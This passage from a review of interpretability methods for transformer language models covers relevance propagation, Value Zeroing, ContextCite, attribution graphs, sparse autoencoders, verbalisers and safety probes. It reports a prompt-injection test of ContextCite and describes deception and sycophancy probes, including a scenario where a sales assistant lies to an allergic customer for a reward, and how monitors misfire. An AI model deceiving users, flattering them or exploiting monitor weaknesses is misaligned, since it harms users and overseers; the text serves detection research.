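Early versions for transformers skipped the feed-forward blocks, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). The attention step is also awkward because it multiplies two things that both depend on the input, the attention weights and the value vectors. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, split the relevance of each product equally between the two. If $O_{jp}$ is number $p$ of a head's output at position $j$, and $R_{jp}$ is its relevance,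 the attention weight $A_{ji}$ on position $i$ gets

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R_{jp}$$

and the value vectors get the other half. (The original adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The half assigned to the weights continues back through the softmax to the queries and keys. Unlike DecompX, AttnLRP can therefore credit a word for directing attention to another word. For normalisation, it treats the divisor as a constant, which avoids the problem with stretching.

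The equal split is a convention, though, and the resulting scores depend on how the calculation is written. If a model multiplies $a$, $b$ and $c$ in one step, the rule gives each factor a third of the relevance. If it first multiplies $a$ by $b$ and then multiplies the result by $c$, the rule gives $c$ half and the other two a quarter each, even though the output is the same.

Achtibat and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2-7b by replacing tokens one after another, once from the most relevant to the least and once in the opposite order. The first order should damage the prediction quickly and the second slowly. The score is the area between the two curves, so higher is better:

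| | Film reviews | Next word on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |
| Earlier LRP without the softmax | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 |

AttnLRP performed best on both tasks, and plain rollout did worse than random. On Wikipedia, rollout weighted by gradients came fairly close to AttnLRP. Like plain rollout, it starts from attention weights, but it uses gradients to tie them to a particular output. The lack of that connection may explain much of plain rollout's poor performance.

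In another test, models answered questions about a passage, and the researchers checked whether the token each method ranked most relevant was inside the correct answer. For Mixtral 8x7b, AttnLRP's top token was inside the answer in 96% of cases, against 50% for the earlier version of LRP. But AtMan, which suppresses tokens inside attention, matched the whole answer better, with an overlap of 0.83 against AttnLRP's 0.72. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the model relied only on the marked answer, which isn't quite true.

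AttnLRP takes about as much computation as a single backward pass, so it is practical for large models. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs relevance propagation on the computation graph that software already builds for gradients, so the method works on many kinds of model without separate code for each.

*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies AttnLRP to models that forecast time series, and uses average relevance as a stand-in for the average squared gradient. The two can differ because relevance also depends on the size of the input. A variable that is usually close to zero gets little relevance even if the forecast is very sensitive to it.

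### Removing information and measuring the change

Interventions need no rule for dividing anything up. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, propose an intervention inside a single layer, called Value Zeroing. To find out how much position $i$ takes from position $j$, they set the value vectors of position $j$ to zero in every head, run the rest of the layer, and compare the new hidden state $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ with the original $\tilde{x}_i$:

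$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\big(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j},\ \tilde{x}_i\big)$$

Value Zeroing leaves the queries, keys and attention weights unchanged, which avoids the side effects of blocking attention. It makes its comparison after the feed-forward step, so it includes that step without approximation.

Mohebbi and colleagues tested Value Zeroing on 4,276 sentences, split evenly between training and testing, in which one word determines the correct form of another. In "The pictures of Martha … not disgust Anne", for example, BERT must predict "do" or "does", and only "pictures" determines which is correct. BERT predicted the correct form 96% of the time, or 99% after fine-tuning. Value Zeroing gave the determining word more weight than the other mixing scores did, while raw attention did worse than random scores.

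They then combined the scores from all layers with rollout, and compared them with the drop in the probability of the correct form when they blanked out each word. The rank correlations for BERT were:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Raw attention | −0.10 | −0.07 |

Value Zeroing did best, but its correlation of 0.31 is still weak. One reason is that a word can lower the probability of the right answer as well as raise it, but a distance between vectors can't be negative. Modarressi and colleagues also criticise this experiment for relying on rollout, which loses the same information here as in ALTI.

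Mohebbi and colleagues conclude, less convincingly, that gradients are unreliable within individual layers. In later layers, probes on the masked position detected singular or plural better, while gradient scores for the deciding word fell. Before fine-tuning, the two measures had a correlation of −0.96 across layers. But both trends would be expected if the information moves from the deciding word to the masked position. Once it has arrived, a probe can find it there, and changing the state at the deciding word has little effect on the prediction. The gradients may therefore be correct for each layer, even though they are a poor measure of how much mixing happens there.

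For long texts, it is often more useful to remove whole sentences from the input. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this to explain why a language model wrote a given statement. They remove a random half or so of the sentences, measure the probability $p$ that the model would still write the same statement, and repeat this with other random selections. Then they fit a linear model to the results:

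$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if not, and the weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The left side uses log-odds, which can take any value, because the sum may fall outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability.

In one example, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite needs only 32 runs to estimate a weight for each sentence, whereas removing each sentence separately would take 98. Normally, 32 measurements couldn't determine 98 weights, but ContextCite fits them with LASSO, which favours solutions in which most weights are zero. This works because most statements depend on only a few sentences.

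Cohen-Wang and colleagues then tested whether the scores predict the effects of new random removals. They added up the weights of the remaining sentences and calculated the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities. They tested two models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets covering question answering and news summaries. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat average attention, gradients, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. Average attention came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi.

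The comparison somewhat favours ContextCite, because it learns from the same kind of random removals that the test uses. But the test removals are new, so its scores have to generalise beyond the removals it learned from.

In a more practical test, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used prompt injection, hiding instructions in the text to change the model's response. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This case is comparatively easy because the researchers planted a single passage with a large effect, but it also has a known right answer.

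ContextCite looks for sentences that caused a statement, whether or not they support it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, that sentence should still get a high score, even though a search for supporting evidence would miss it.

### What counts as evidence that a score is right?

The strongest test of an attribution score is whether it predicts how the output changes after an intervention. Many papers have also checked one method against another, as Abnar and Zuidema did with rollout and gradients.

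Agreement between two methods is weak evidence because both can miss the same thing. Raw attention and ALTI, for example, could agree perfectly even though both missed that a word made the answer less likely. If two methods disagree, the comparison alone doesn't show which is wrong. Mohebbi and colleagues note that different versions of gradient scores disagree considerably, which makes them a poor standard for judging other methods. By contrast, a claim such as "removing this sentence will halve the odds of the answer" can be tested directly by removing the sentence and measuring how the odds change.

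Even so, a serious weakness of removal tests is that deleting words can create unnatural text. If a review loses half its words, the model may become less confident because the text is unlike its training data, rather than because the missing words mattered. Masking half the tokens instead doesn't fully solve this, because BERT was trained with only a small share of tokens masked. Value Zeroing leaves the input text unchanged but may still produce hidden states that never occur in normal use.

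Achtibat and colleagues reduce this problem by replacing tokens in two different orders and comparing the results. After the same number of replacements, both texts are damaged to a similar extent, so a gap between the curves is more likely to come from which words were replaced. They acknowledge that the results still depend on what replaces the tokens.

The choice of test can also change which method looks better. In Modarressi and colleagues' experiments, integrated gradients outperformed ALTI on datasets of paired texts, such as those for natural language inference. ALTI had scored best in every comparison in the paper that introduced it, which used other datasets and deleted tokens instead of masking them. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines a similar mismatch between relevance scores and the effect of removing one token at a time.

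A sensible way to trace a particular decision is to find candidate words with a method that needs little compute, such as AttnLRP, and then test them by changing the text. Replacing a word with a natural alternative, such as "hates" with "loves", is usually better than deleting it, because the sentence stays grammatical and it is clear which alternative is being compared.

### Tracing through features

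Scores for input words show which words influenced an output but not what the model did with them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) to show the steps in between.

They start with a set of features, which are patterns of activity that a separately trained network learns to detect in the model's hidden states. Only a few features are active at any one position, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas". The network, called a cross-layer transcoder, replaces the model's feed-forward steps. Each feature reads from the hidden state in one layer and can add to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones.

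For a given prompt, the researchers hold the attention weights and the divisors in normalisation at the values the original model computed. They also add error terms to make up for whatever the features fail to reproduce. Everything between one feature and the next is then linear, so the input to a target feature $t$ is a sum over the sources $s$ that feed it, plus a constant:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s \to t} + b_t$$

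Here $a_s$ is how active source $s$ is, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to target $t$. Sources include other features, input tokens and error terms. Each product $a_s w_{s \to t}$ becomes an arrow in the graph.

In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed a path from "Dallas" to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to lead to "Austin". To check this, they replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of California features, and the model's output changed to "Sacramento".

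A graph can trace a Texas feature back to "Dallas" even when the feature is active at the position of a later word, which avoids one difficulty with reading hidden states by position. The graph records each feature's position, but we interpret each step by what the feature represents.

One main gap in the graphs is that they treat attention weights as fixed, so they can show what a head moved from a position but not why it attended there. DecompX has the same limitation. Later in 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues partly addressed it in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They split each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, which is possible because the query and key are both sums over features.

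The other gap is the error terms, which make the total correct but represent something nobody has identified. If a target feature receives 3 from Texas, 1 from "capital" and 2 from error terms, a third of its input is unexplained, and an important word may have acted through that third. When run without error terms and left to compute its own attention, the best replacement for Anthropic's 18-layer test model picked the same next token as the original only about half the time. Ameisen and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An attribution graph is therefore best seen as a source of hypotheses, which the researchers can test by changing the features, as they did with Texas.

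### When words only matter together

Some decisions can't be split into a separate contribution from each word. Suppose a model answers "yes" only when exactly one of the words "refund" and "cancel" is present. If a message contains both, the answer is "no". A decoder might recover both words from the hidden states without error, and both matter, since deleting either one would change the answer to "yes". But neither word favours "yes" or "no" by itself, because "refund" leads to "yes" if "cancel" is missing and to "no" if it is present.

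Write $a$ and $b$ for the two words, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, and let an output of 1 mean "yes". The simplest formula for this model is $a + b - 2ab$. A second model answers "yes" when at least one of the words is present, which corresponds to $a + b - ab$. When both words are present, each word gets the following score:

| | Exactly one word needed | At least one word needed |
|---|---|---|
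| Output with the word minus output without it | −1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | −1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from neither word | 0 | 0.5 |
| Linear fit to all four combinations | 0 | 0.5 |

In the first model, integrated gradients and the linear fit score both words zero because the positive and negative effects cancel out, although changing either word reverses the answer. In the second model, deletion and gradient times input score both words zero, although the two words together are the only reason for the "yes". Each word is enough on its own, so removing one changes nothing.

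Agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are right. Deletion and gradient times input agree in both columns of the table, but in the second column they both miss the words responsible for the output.

Ordinary text is often redundant in this way. A review may call a film "awful" in one sentence and "dreadful" in another, and deleting only one of them may leave the prediction unchanged. ContextCite handles this better than a method that deletes one sentence at a time, because its random selections sometimes leave out both.

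One reply from defenders of attribution is to score groups of words as well as single words. The interaction between two words is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't explain:

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

This is −2 for the first model and −1 for the second, which correctly shows that the words don't act independently in either. The computation grows quickly with the length of the text. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs and about $10^{30}$ groups of all sizes. Scoring sentences instead of words keeps these numbers manageable, but it can hide interactions between words in the same sentence.

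A second reply is that a score only makes sense relative to a stated comparison. Integrated gradients gave both words zero in the first model because it compared the message with one containing neither word, for which the answer is also "no". If the comparison is a message containing only "cancel", adding "refund" changes the answer from "yes" to "no", so "refund" gets the full −1. Both results are correct for their respective comparisons, so anyone who reports such scores should say which comparison they used.

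In ContextCite's Antarctica example, two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and removing both changed the log-odds by nearly the sum of the changes from removing each alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that linear models often fit well. This is encouraging for questions whose answers are stated in the text, but a rule with exceptions, or a safety filter that reacts to a combination of words, could behave more like the "refund" and "cancel" model.

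### The impossibility result

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that methods that are complete and linear can fail even at simpler questions. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline. It is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sums of its scores for each model. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

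Bilodeau and colleagues show that some feature attribution scores can be no better than random guessing at predicting whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output. This result applies when the class of possible models is rich enough, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

A complete method can give a feature the same score in two models that respond in opposite ways to a small change in that feature. For example, the single-feature models $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$ both go from 0 at a baseline of 0 to 1 at an input of 1, so a complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both. But the slope at the input is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, so a small increase in $x$ raises the output of $f$ and lowers that of $g$.

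The plain gradient answers this question correctly but fails on the switch example, where integrated gradients succeeds. So the theorem means that attribution scores can add up to the right total without answering the question someone has in mind. It doesn't mean that attribution is useless in general.

The theorem is also a worst-case result, showing that the scores mislead for some possible models, not that they usually mislead for trained language models. It doesn't cover AttnLRP and DecompX to the extent that they aren't linear in this sense, but the one-feature example shows that conserving the total doesn't protect them from the same kind of mistake.

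Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly on inputs that test it. To test whether a sentence caused an answer, a researcher would choose a replacement for the sentence and run the model again, with and without the other sentences that might have had the same effect.

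## What can probes and activation-reading tools say about specific inputs?

Tools that read hidden states can show that information is present at a position, but further tests are needed to show whether the word at that position supplied it and whether the model used it. A deception probe can highlight a harmless word because of an instruction several sentences earlier, and a fluent description of a hidden state may only restate the prompt.

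### Highlighted words

Many safety monitors are probes for properties such as deception or harmful intent. A linear probe gives every position a score

$$z_t = \theta \cdot h_t + b$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state at position $t$, and $\theta$ and $b$ are learned. Researchers often display the scores by colouring the words. In a decoder, a bright colour may be due to the word itself, to earlier text, or to the two together.

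A monitor usually has to pool these scores into one number per conversation, and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) lists several rules for doing so. Suppose a conversation has 1,000 tokens, of which ten in a row score 5 and all the others score 0:

| Pooling rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 0.05 |
| Last token | 0 |
| Highest mean over 16 tokens in a row | 3.1 |
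| Highest single token | 5 |

The window of 16 tokens comes from *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026). For long texts, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) proposes using the highest-scoring token instead of a weighted average, so that the surrounding text doesn't dilute a short harmful passage.

The rule also affects how much a single token's score means. If the training label applies to a whole reply and the probe averages over the reply, the average can be right even when the high scores are on the wrong words. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) instead labels each named entity as supported or hallucinated, gives all its tokens that label in training, and uses the highest token score as the entity's final score. A high score then supports a claim about the entity, but not about one token within it.

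Some displays also smooth the scores. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses

$$\hat{z}_t = 0.1\,z_t + 0.9\,\hat{z}_{t-1}$$

so a single token that scores 10 among zeros gets a smoothed score of 1, and the next token still gets 0.9. The smoothing itself therefore carries scores to later words, in addition to whatever attention has already mixed in.

### A deception probe, token by token

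*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) builds deception probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 306 true facts. Each fact appears in two conversations that differ only in whether the system prompt calls the assistant honest or deceptive. The assistant's reply is the start of the fact, such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as", and the probes use only the hidden states of the reply.

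One version of the probe scores every token in the reply and averages the scores. Bajwa and Poesio show the token scores for one pair of conversations as a heatmap, in which red means that a token "reads as more deceptive". They point out that the two replies contain identical words, so differences in colour reflect the context, and a red "Pluto" therefore doesn't mean that the word itself is deceptive.

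The probed tokens exclude the system prompt because it contains the answer. But attention can carry information about the word "deceptive" into the hidden states of the reply, so a probe could succeed on this data just by detecting that the word occurred earlier.

A second dataset makes this explanation less likely. In one example, a sales assistant tells a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt isn't made of cotton. In the honest version, the system prompt also describes the T-shirt as cotton-free. In the deceptive version, it describes the T-shirt as cotton and includes a promise of a high reward for a sale. The reply is the same in both, and neither system prompt contains the word "deceptive". Across 54 such examples, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.992, meaning a randomly chosen deceptive example scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one 99.2% of the time.

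The words in the reply can't explain that result, so the scores must reflect the system prompt. However, a reader could also tell the two versions apart from the text alone, because one of them describes the shirt as cotton. The deceptive version is also 26 tokens longer and mentions rewards, which gives the probe other things to detect. The replies were written in advance, so the model never decided to lie. The 0.992 result shows that the reply's hidden states carry information about the situation, but it doesn't show that the model intended to deceive anyone.

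On a third dataset, where the system prompt and question stay the same and only the reply differs, the best probe's AUROC dropped to 0.706. The score should drop if the probes rely mainly on the system prompt. Bajwa and Poesio suggest model size as another reason, since an earlier probe reached 0.964 on the same dataset with a 70-billion-parameter model.

The word at the probed position matters more in the sycophancy test. A professor states a belief, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and the assistant either agrees or gives the right answer. The two replies differ only in the final number. The simplest kind of probe reached an AUROC of 0.879 when it used only the last token and 0.802 when it averaged over the reply.

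Even here, the final "5" is sycophantic only because the professor said it first and it is wrong. If the professor had been right, agreeing would have been honest. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not check whether their probes simply detect agreement.

Probes can also make the opposite mistake and respond to a word regardless of its context. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* gives examples in which most of the probes it compares flag harmless discussions of video game strategy because of individual keywords. Highlighting alone can't show whether a probe is responding to the highlighted word or to what came before it.

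### Does a feature's label describe the word or its context?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few active features:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training brings $\hat{h}$ close to $h$ while keeping almost all the entries of $f$ at zero. A person or a language model labels a feature by looking at the texts where it is most active.

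Suppose a feature is most active on "wait" in passages where a model abandons one approach to a problem and tries another. The labels "the word 'wait'" and "a change of plan" would both fit those examples. Choosing between them requires texts that contain only one of the two.

How often features respond to words rather than contexts depends heavily on the definition. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, fed single tokens to GPT-2 small, preceded only by a start marker. In layer 8, 76% of the features in a widely used SAE responded to at least one token by itself, though context may still affect how strongly they respond. They estimate that 35–45% of the features reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs.

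*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used SAEs from the same collection but a much stricter definition, counting only features that respond to one complete word and its variants. The word has to fill at least 60% of a feature's 20 top slots, and the second-highest activation has to be at least 30% below the highest. Only 364 features in GPT-2 small met these criteria, and 91% of them were in the first layer. The paper reports this as 1.48% because it divides by the number of features in one layer, but 364 is 0.12% of the 294,912 features in all twelve layers. Including pieces of words would raise the count to 4,227.

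The two studies don't contradict each other. A feature that responds to "Monday", "Tuesday" and "Friday" in any context could count as a token feature for Dooms and Wilhelm, but Cho and colleagues would exclude it because no single word dominates.

Cho and colleagues also checked automatically generated labels. The label contained the feature's top word for 64% of the single-word features and 8% of the others. The remaining 92% of the labels for those other features do not necessarily all describe context, since some may describe words without naming the top one, as "days of the week" does.

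In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring how many features represent something beyond the wording. They randomly sampled 1,000 features from an SAE for Qwen3.5-9B-Base and collected ten texts that strongly activated each one. A feature passed their blinded test if at least six of its texts shared a concept that a surface rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, could not explain. Only 17.2% passed, but the rest aren't all word features, because features with no clear pattern also fail.

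The share rose to 34.8% when Wang and colleagues trained an SAE on hidden states averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. But each feature then describes a whole passage, so it is less useful for tracing a decision to a particular word.

Labels about reasoning seem especially unreliable. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they then inserted a few of the words that most activate it into ordinary text. This raised the activity of 45–90% of the features, depending on the combination.

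The range includes small effects, and Ma and colleagues classified each feature by its strongest result across several ways of inserting words. Counting only large effects gives 23–66% in their main results, which is still a lot for features that supposedly represent reasoning.

A language model searched for counterexamples to 248 features that had not responded to the inserted words. It wrote non-reasoning texts that activated the feature, and paraphrased reasoning so that the feature barely activated. None of the 248 counted as a genuine reasoning feature. This standard is demanding because the search could run for ten rounds and a useful feature might still have a few exceptions. The result applies only to features chosen by this selection method, and several features together could still represent reasoning.

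Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness when they rewrote passages about backtracking to remove words such as "wait". The best feature from each ordinary SAE detected fewer than 5% of the rewritten passages, while the best feature from the SAE trained on averages detected 66%.

An accurate label doesn't show whether the model depends on the feature. Cho and colleagues switched off features tied to single tokens and measured how much the model's score for that token fell. The drop was statistically significant in 178 of the 208 combinations of layer, model and SAE. But with one family of SAEs, the token's rank among the model's predictions recovered to within a factor of two 96–98% of the time. Other parts of the model apparently supplied the same information. Attribution graphs can help because they trace a feature's effects.

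### Turning hidden states into text

Other tools use a language model, the verbaliser, to describe the hidden states of a target model. The two are often copies of the same model. Patchscopes copies one hidden state from the target into the verbaliser while it processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is", which the verbaliser then completes. In LatentQA, researchers fine-tune the verbaliser to answer questions about hidden states, usually giving it the states at all positions of one layer. *Activation Oracles* (2025) extends this approach with more varied training data, so that the verbaliser can answer arbitrary questions. The goal is for the verbaliser to report information that the hidden states contain but the text doesn't mention.

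The hidden states also contain the input text, which makes the verbaliser's answers hard to interpret. If the input mentions the United States and the verbaliser answers "dollar" to a question about the currency, it may have read the currency from the target model's hidden state, or it may have read only "United States" and supplied "dollar" from its own knowledge.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on six sets of factual questions that researchers had used to evaluate such tools. By privileged information they mean information that one can get from a model's internal states but not by prompting it. As a baseline, they gave the same kind of model the input text and the question, but no hidden states. The average accuracies were:

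| | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verbaliser trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The text-only model did better even though the comparison favoured Patchscopes, which got one attempt for every layer of the verbaliser and was counted as correct if any attempt contained the answer.

These results show that the questions can't demonstrate access to privileged information, but they don't show that the verbalisers worked from the text. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the verbalisers could have done so. They trained a model to reconstruct the input from the target's layer 15 hidden states, then gave a second model only the reconstruction and the question. When the reconstruction used the states at all positions, the second model's average accuracy was again 0.64. The states therefore contain enough of the prompt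 to explain the LatentQA result, which is consistent with SIPIT's exact reconstructions. When the reconstruction used one hidden state, accuracy was about 0.3, compared with about 0.1 for Patchscopes with one attempt from that layer.

Li and colleagues then wrote biographies of invented people and trained the target on them, so that it had learned facts that the verbaliser had not. In one version, people's attributes matched what their names suggested. The LatentQA verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time, but a model that was not given the hidden states also did so 36% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes among the people, the verbaliser's accuracy fell to 3% on countries and was at most 8% on each of the six attributes. When they used invented attributes, both tools scored zero on every attribute.

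The zeros are less informative than they look, because correct answers required the verbaliser to produce invented names it had never seen. The shuffled version is better evidence, since all the answers were familiar words. When the verbaliser described a target trained on the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original attributes more often than the shuffled ones, so it seems to have guessed from the names.

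Verbalisers may have failed partly because the hidden states didn't contain the attributes in a readable form. In a further experiment with invented attributes, even a linear probe trained directly on the target's states got only 18–38% right. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so always giving the most common one would score at least 10%.

### Questions that the text can't answer

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) accept the objection, which they call text inversion, and try to train and test verbalisers in ways that avoid it. They used a language model to split another model's written reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second part. The question should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from its hidden states. For example, the question might be why the model is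 about to abandon its current approach.

Replacing the LatentQA questions with these raised an activation oracle's score on AObench, their new set of tests, from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero is chance. Three further changes, including using hidden states from several layers, raised the score to 0.435. The new questions don't completely remove the objection, because a language model judged how hard they were to answer from the text, and it could have been wrong.

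The direct comparison with a text-only model is more convincing. On questions about why Qwen3-8B backtracks, the original activation oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 when it received the hidden states of the last 50 tokens, which was higher than Qwen3-8B scored on the same questions with the full text. With only the last hidden state, the oracle scored 1.26. The result suggests that an oracle can sometimes provide information beyond what a model gets from reading the text, although 2.10 out of 5 is a low score and the questions came from a single task.

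Bauer and colleagues say that their improved oracles still often make things up. One remedy is to ask the same question several times and keep only answers that recur. When asked to name a secret word, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten answers had to agree, it gave an answer for only 19.4% of the items but was right on 94.3% of those. Agreement makes an answer more reliable but doesn't show where it came from, since a verbaliser that guesses a country from a person's name could make the same guess ten times.

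They expect more from natural language autoencoders, another 2026 method, which learns to describe hidden states without human-written answers. An autoencoder has to rebuild its input from a compressed version, in this case a text. The text could still restate the prompt, since a good summary of the prompt could also help rebuild the hidden state.

### Testing a claim about one word

To find out whether a tool is responding to a word or to its context, one can vary each separately. In a decoder, the part of the context that changes has to come before the word. Suppose a harmful-intent probe gives the following scores at one position:

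| Word at the position | After a discussion of a video game | After a threat to a neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| "attack" | 2 | 6 |
| "greet" | 1 | 1 |

Changing the context from the video game discussion to the threat raises the probe's score by 4 when the word is "attack" but has no effect when the word is "greet". Changing the word from "greet" to "attack" raises the score by 5 in the threat but by only 1 in the video game discussion. A researcher who made only one of these comparisons could conclude that the word hardly matters or that the context doesn't. The four scores together show that the probe responds mainly to the combination of word and context.

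Many published tests make only one of the two comparisons. Bajwa and Poesio's T-shirt example changes only the context of the words, while Ma and colleagues change only the words themselves.

A text-only baseline tests whether the hidden states add anything to the input. It should receive all the text that could have influenced the states, including the system prompt. In the T-shirt example, a baseline given only the reply would have to guess, which would make the probe look better than it is.

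A probe that does no better than a text-only model can still be useful as a monitor, although its scores are not evidence that the probed model's activations contain information the text doesn't reveal. Bajwa and Poesio cite a probe for high-stakes conversations that rivalled fine-tuned language models while using as little as a millionth of the computation.

For verbalisers, Li and colleagues suggest using questions that the target and the verbaliser answer differently when they see the same text. If the target's hidden states make the verbaliser switch to the target's answer, the verbaliser's own knowledge can't explain the switch. One can also keep the question fixed and swap in hidden states from another input. If the verbaliser's description doesn't change, it didn't depend on the states.

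Only an intervention can show whether the model uses what a tool finds. Bajwa and Poesio added their probes' directions to the model's hidden states and measured the effect in two ways. First, they asked the model whether a conversation had a given property, and measured the shift in its answer as a fraction of the normal gap between conversations with and without the property, so a value of 1 means the full gap. Second, they let the model write replies, which another language model rated from 1 to 10.

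For high-stakes conversations, the strongest intervention shifted the model's answer by 1.34 on real conversations, but the average rating of its replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. The intervention thus raised the model's assessment of how serious the conversation was without changing its replies very much. One deception probe had an AUROC of 0.974 on the dataset with the T-shirt example, yet adding its direction made the model slightly less likely to call a conversation deceptive. A direction can therefore detect a property well without having the expected effect on the model. The ratings are rather uncertain because they come from a single language model that Bajwa and Poesio did not check against human judgements.

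To test the hidden state at a particular word, researchers have to patch the activation at that word's position rather than add a direction to the whole conversation. Testing the word itself requires changing the input.
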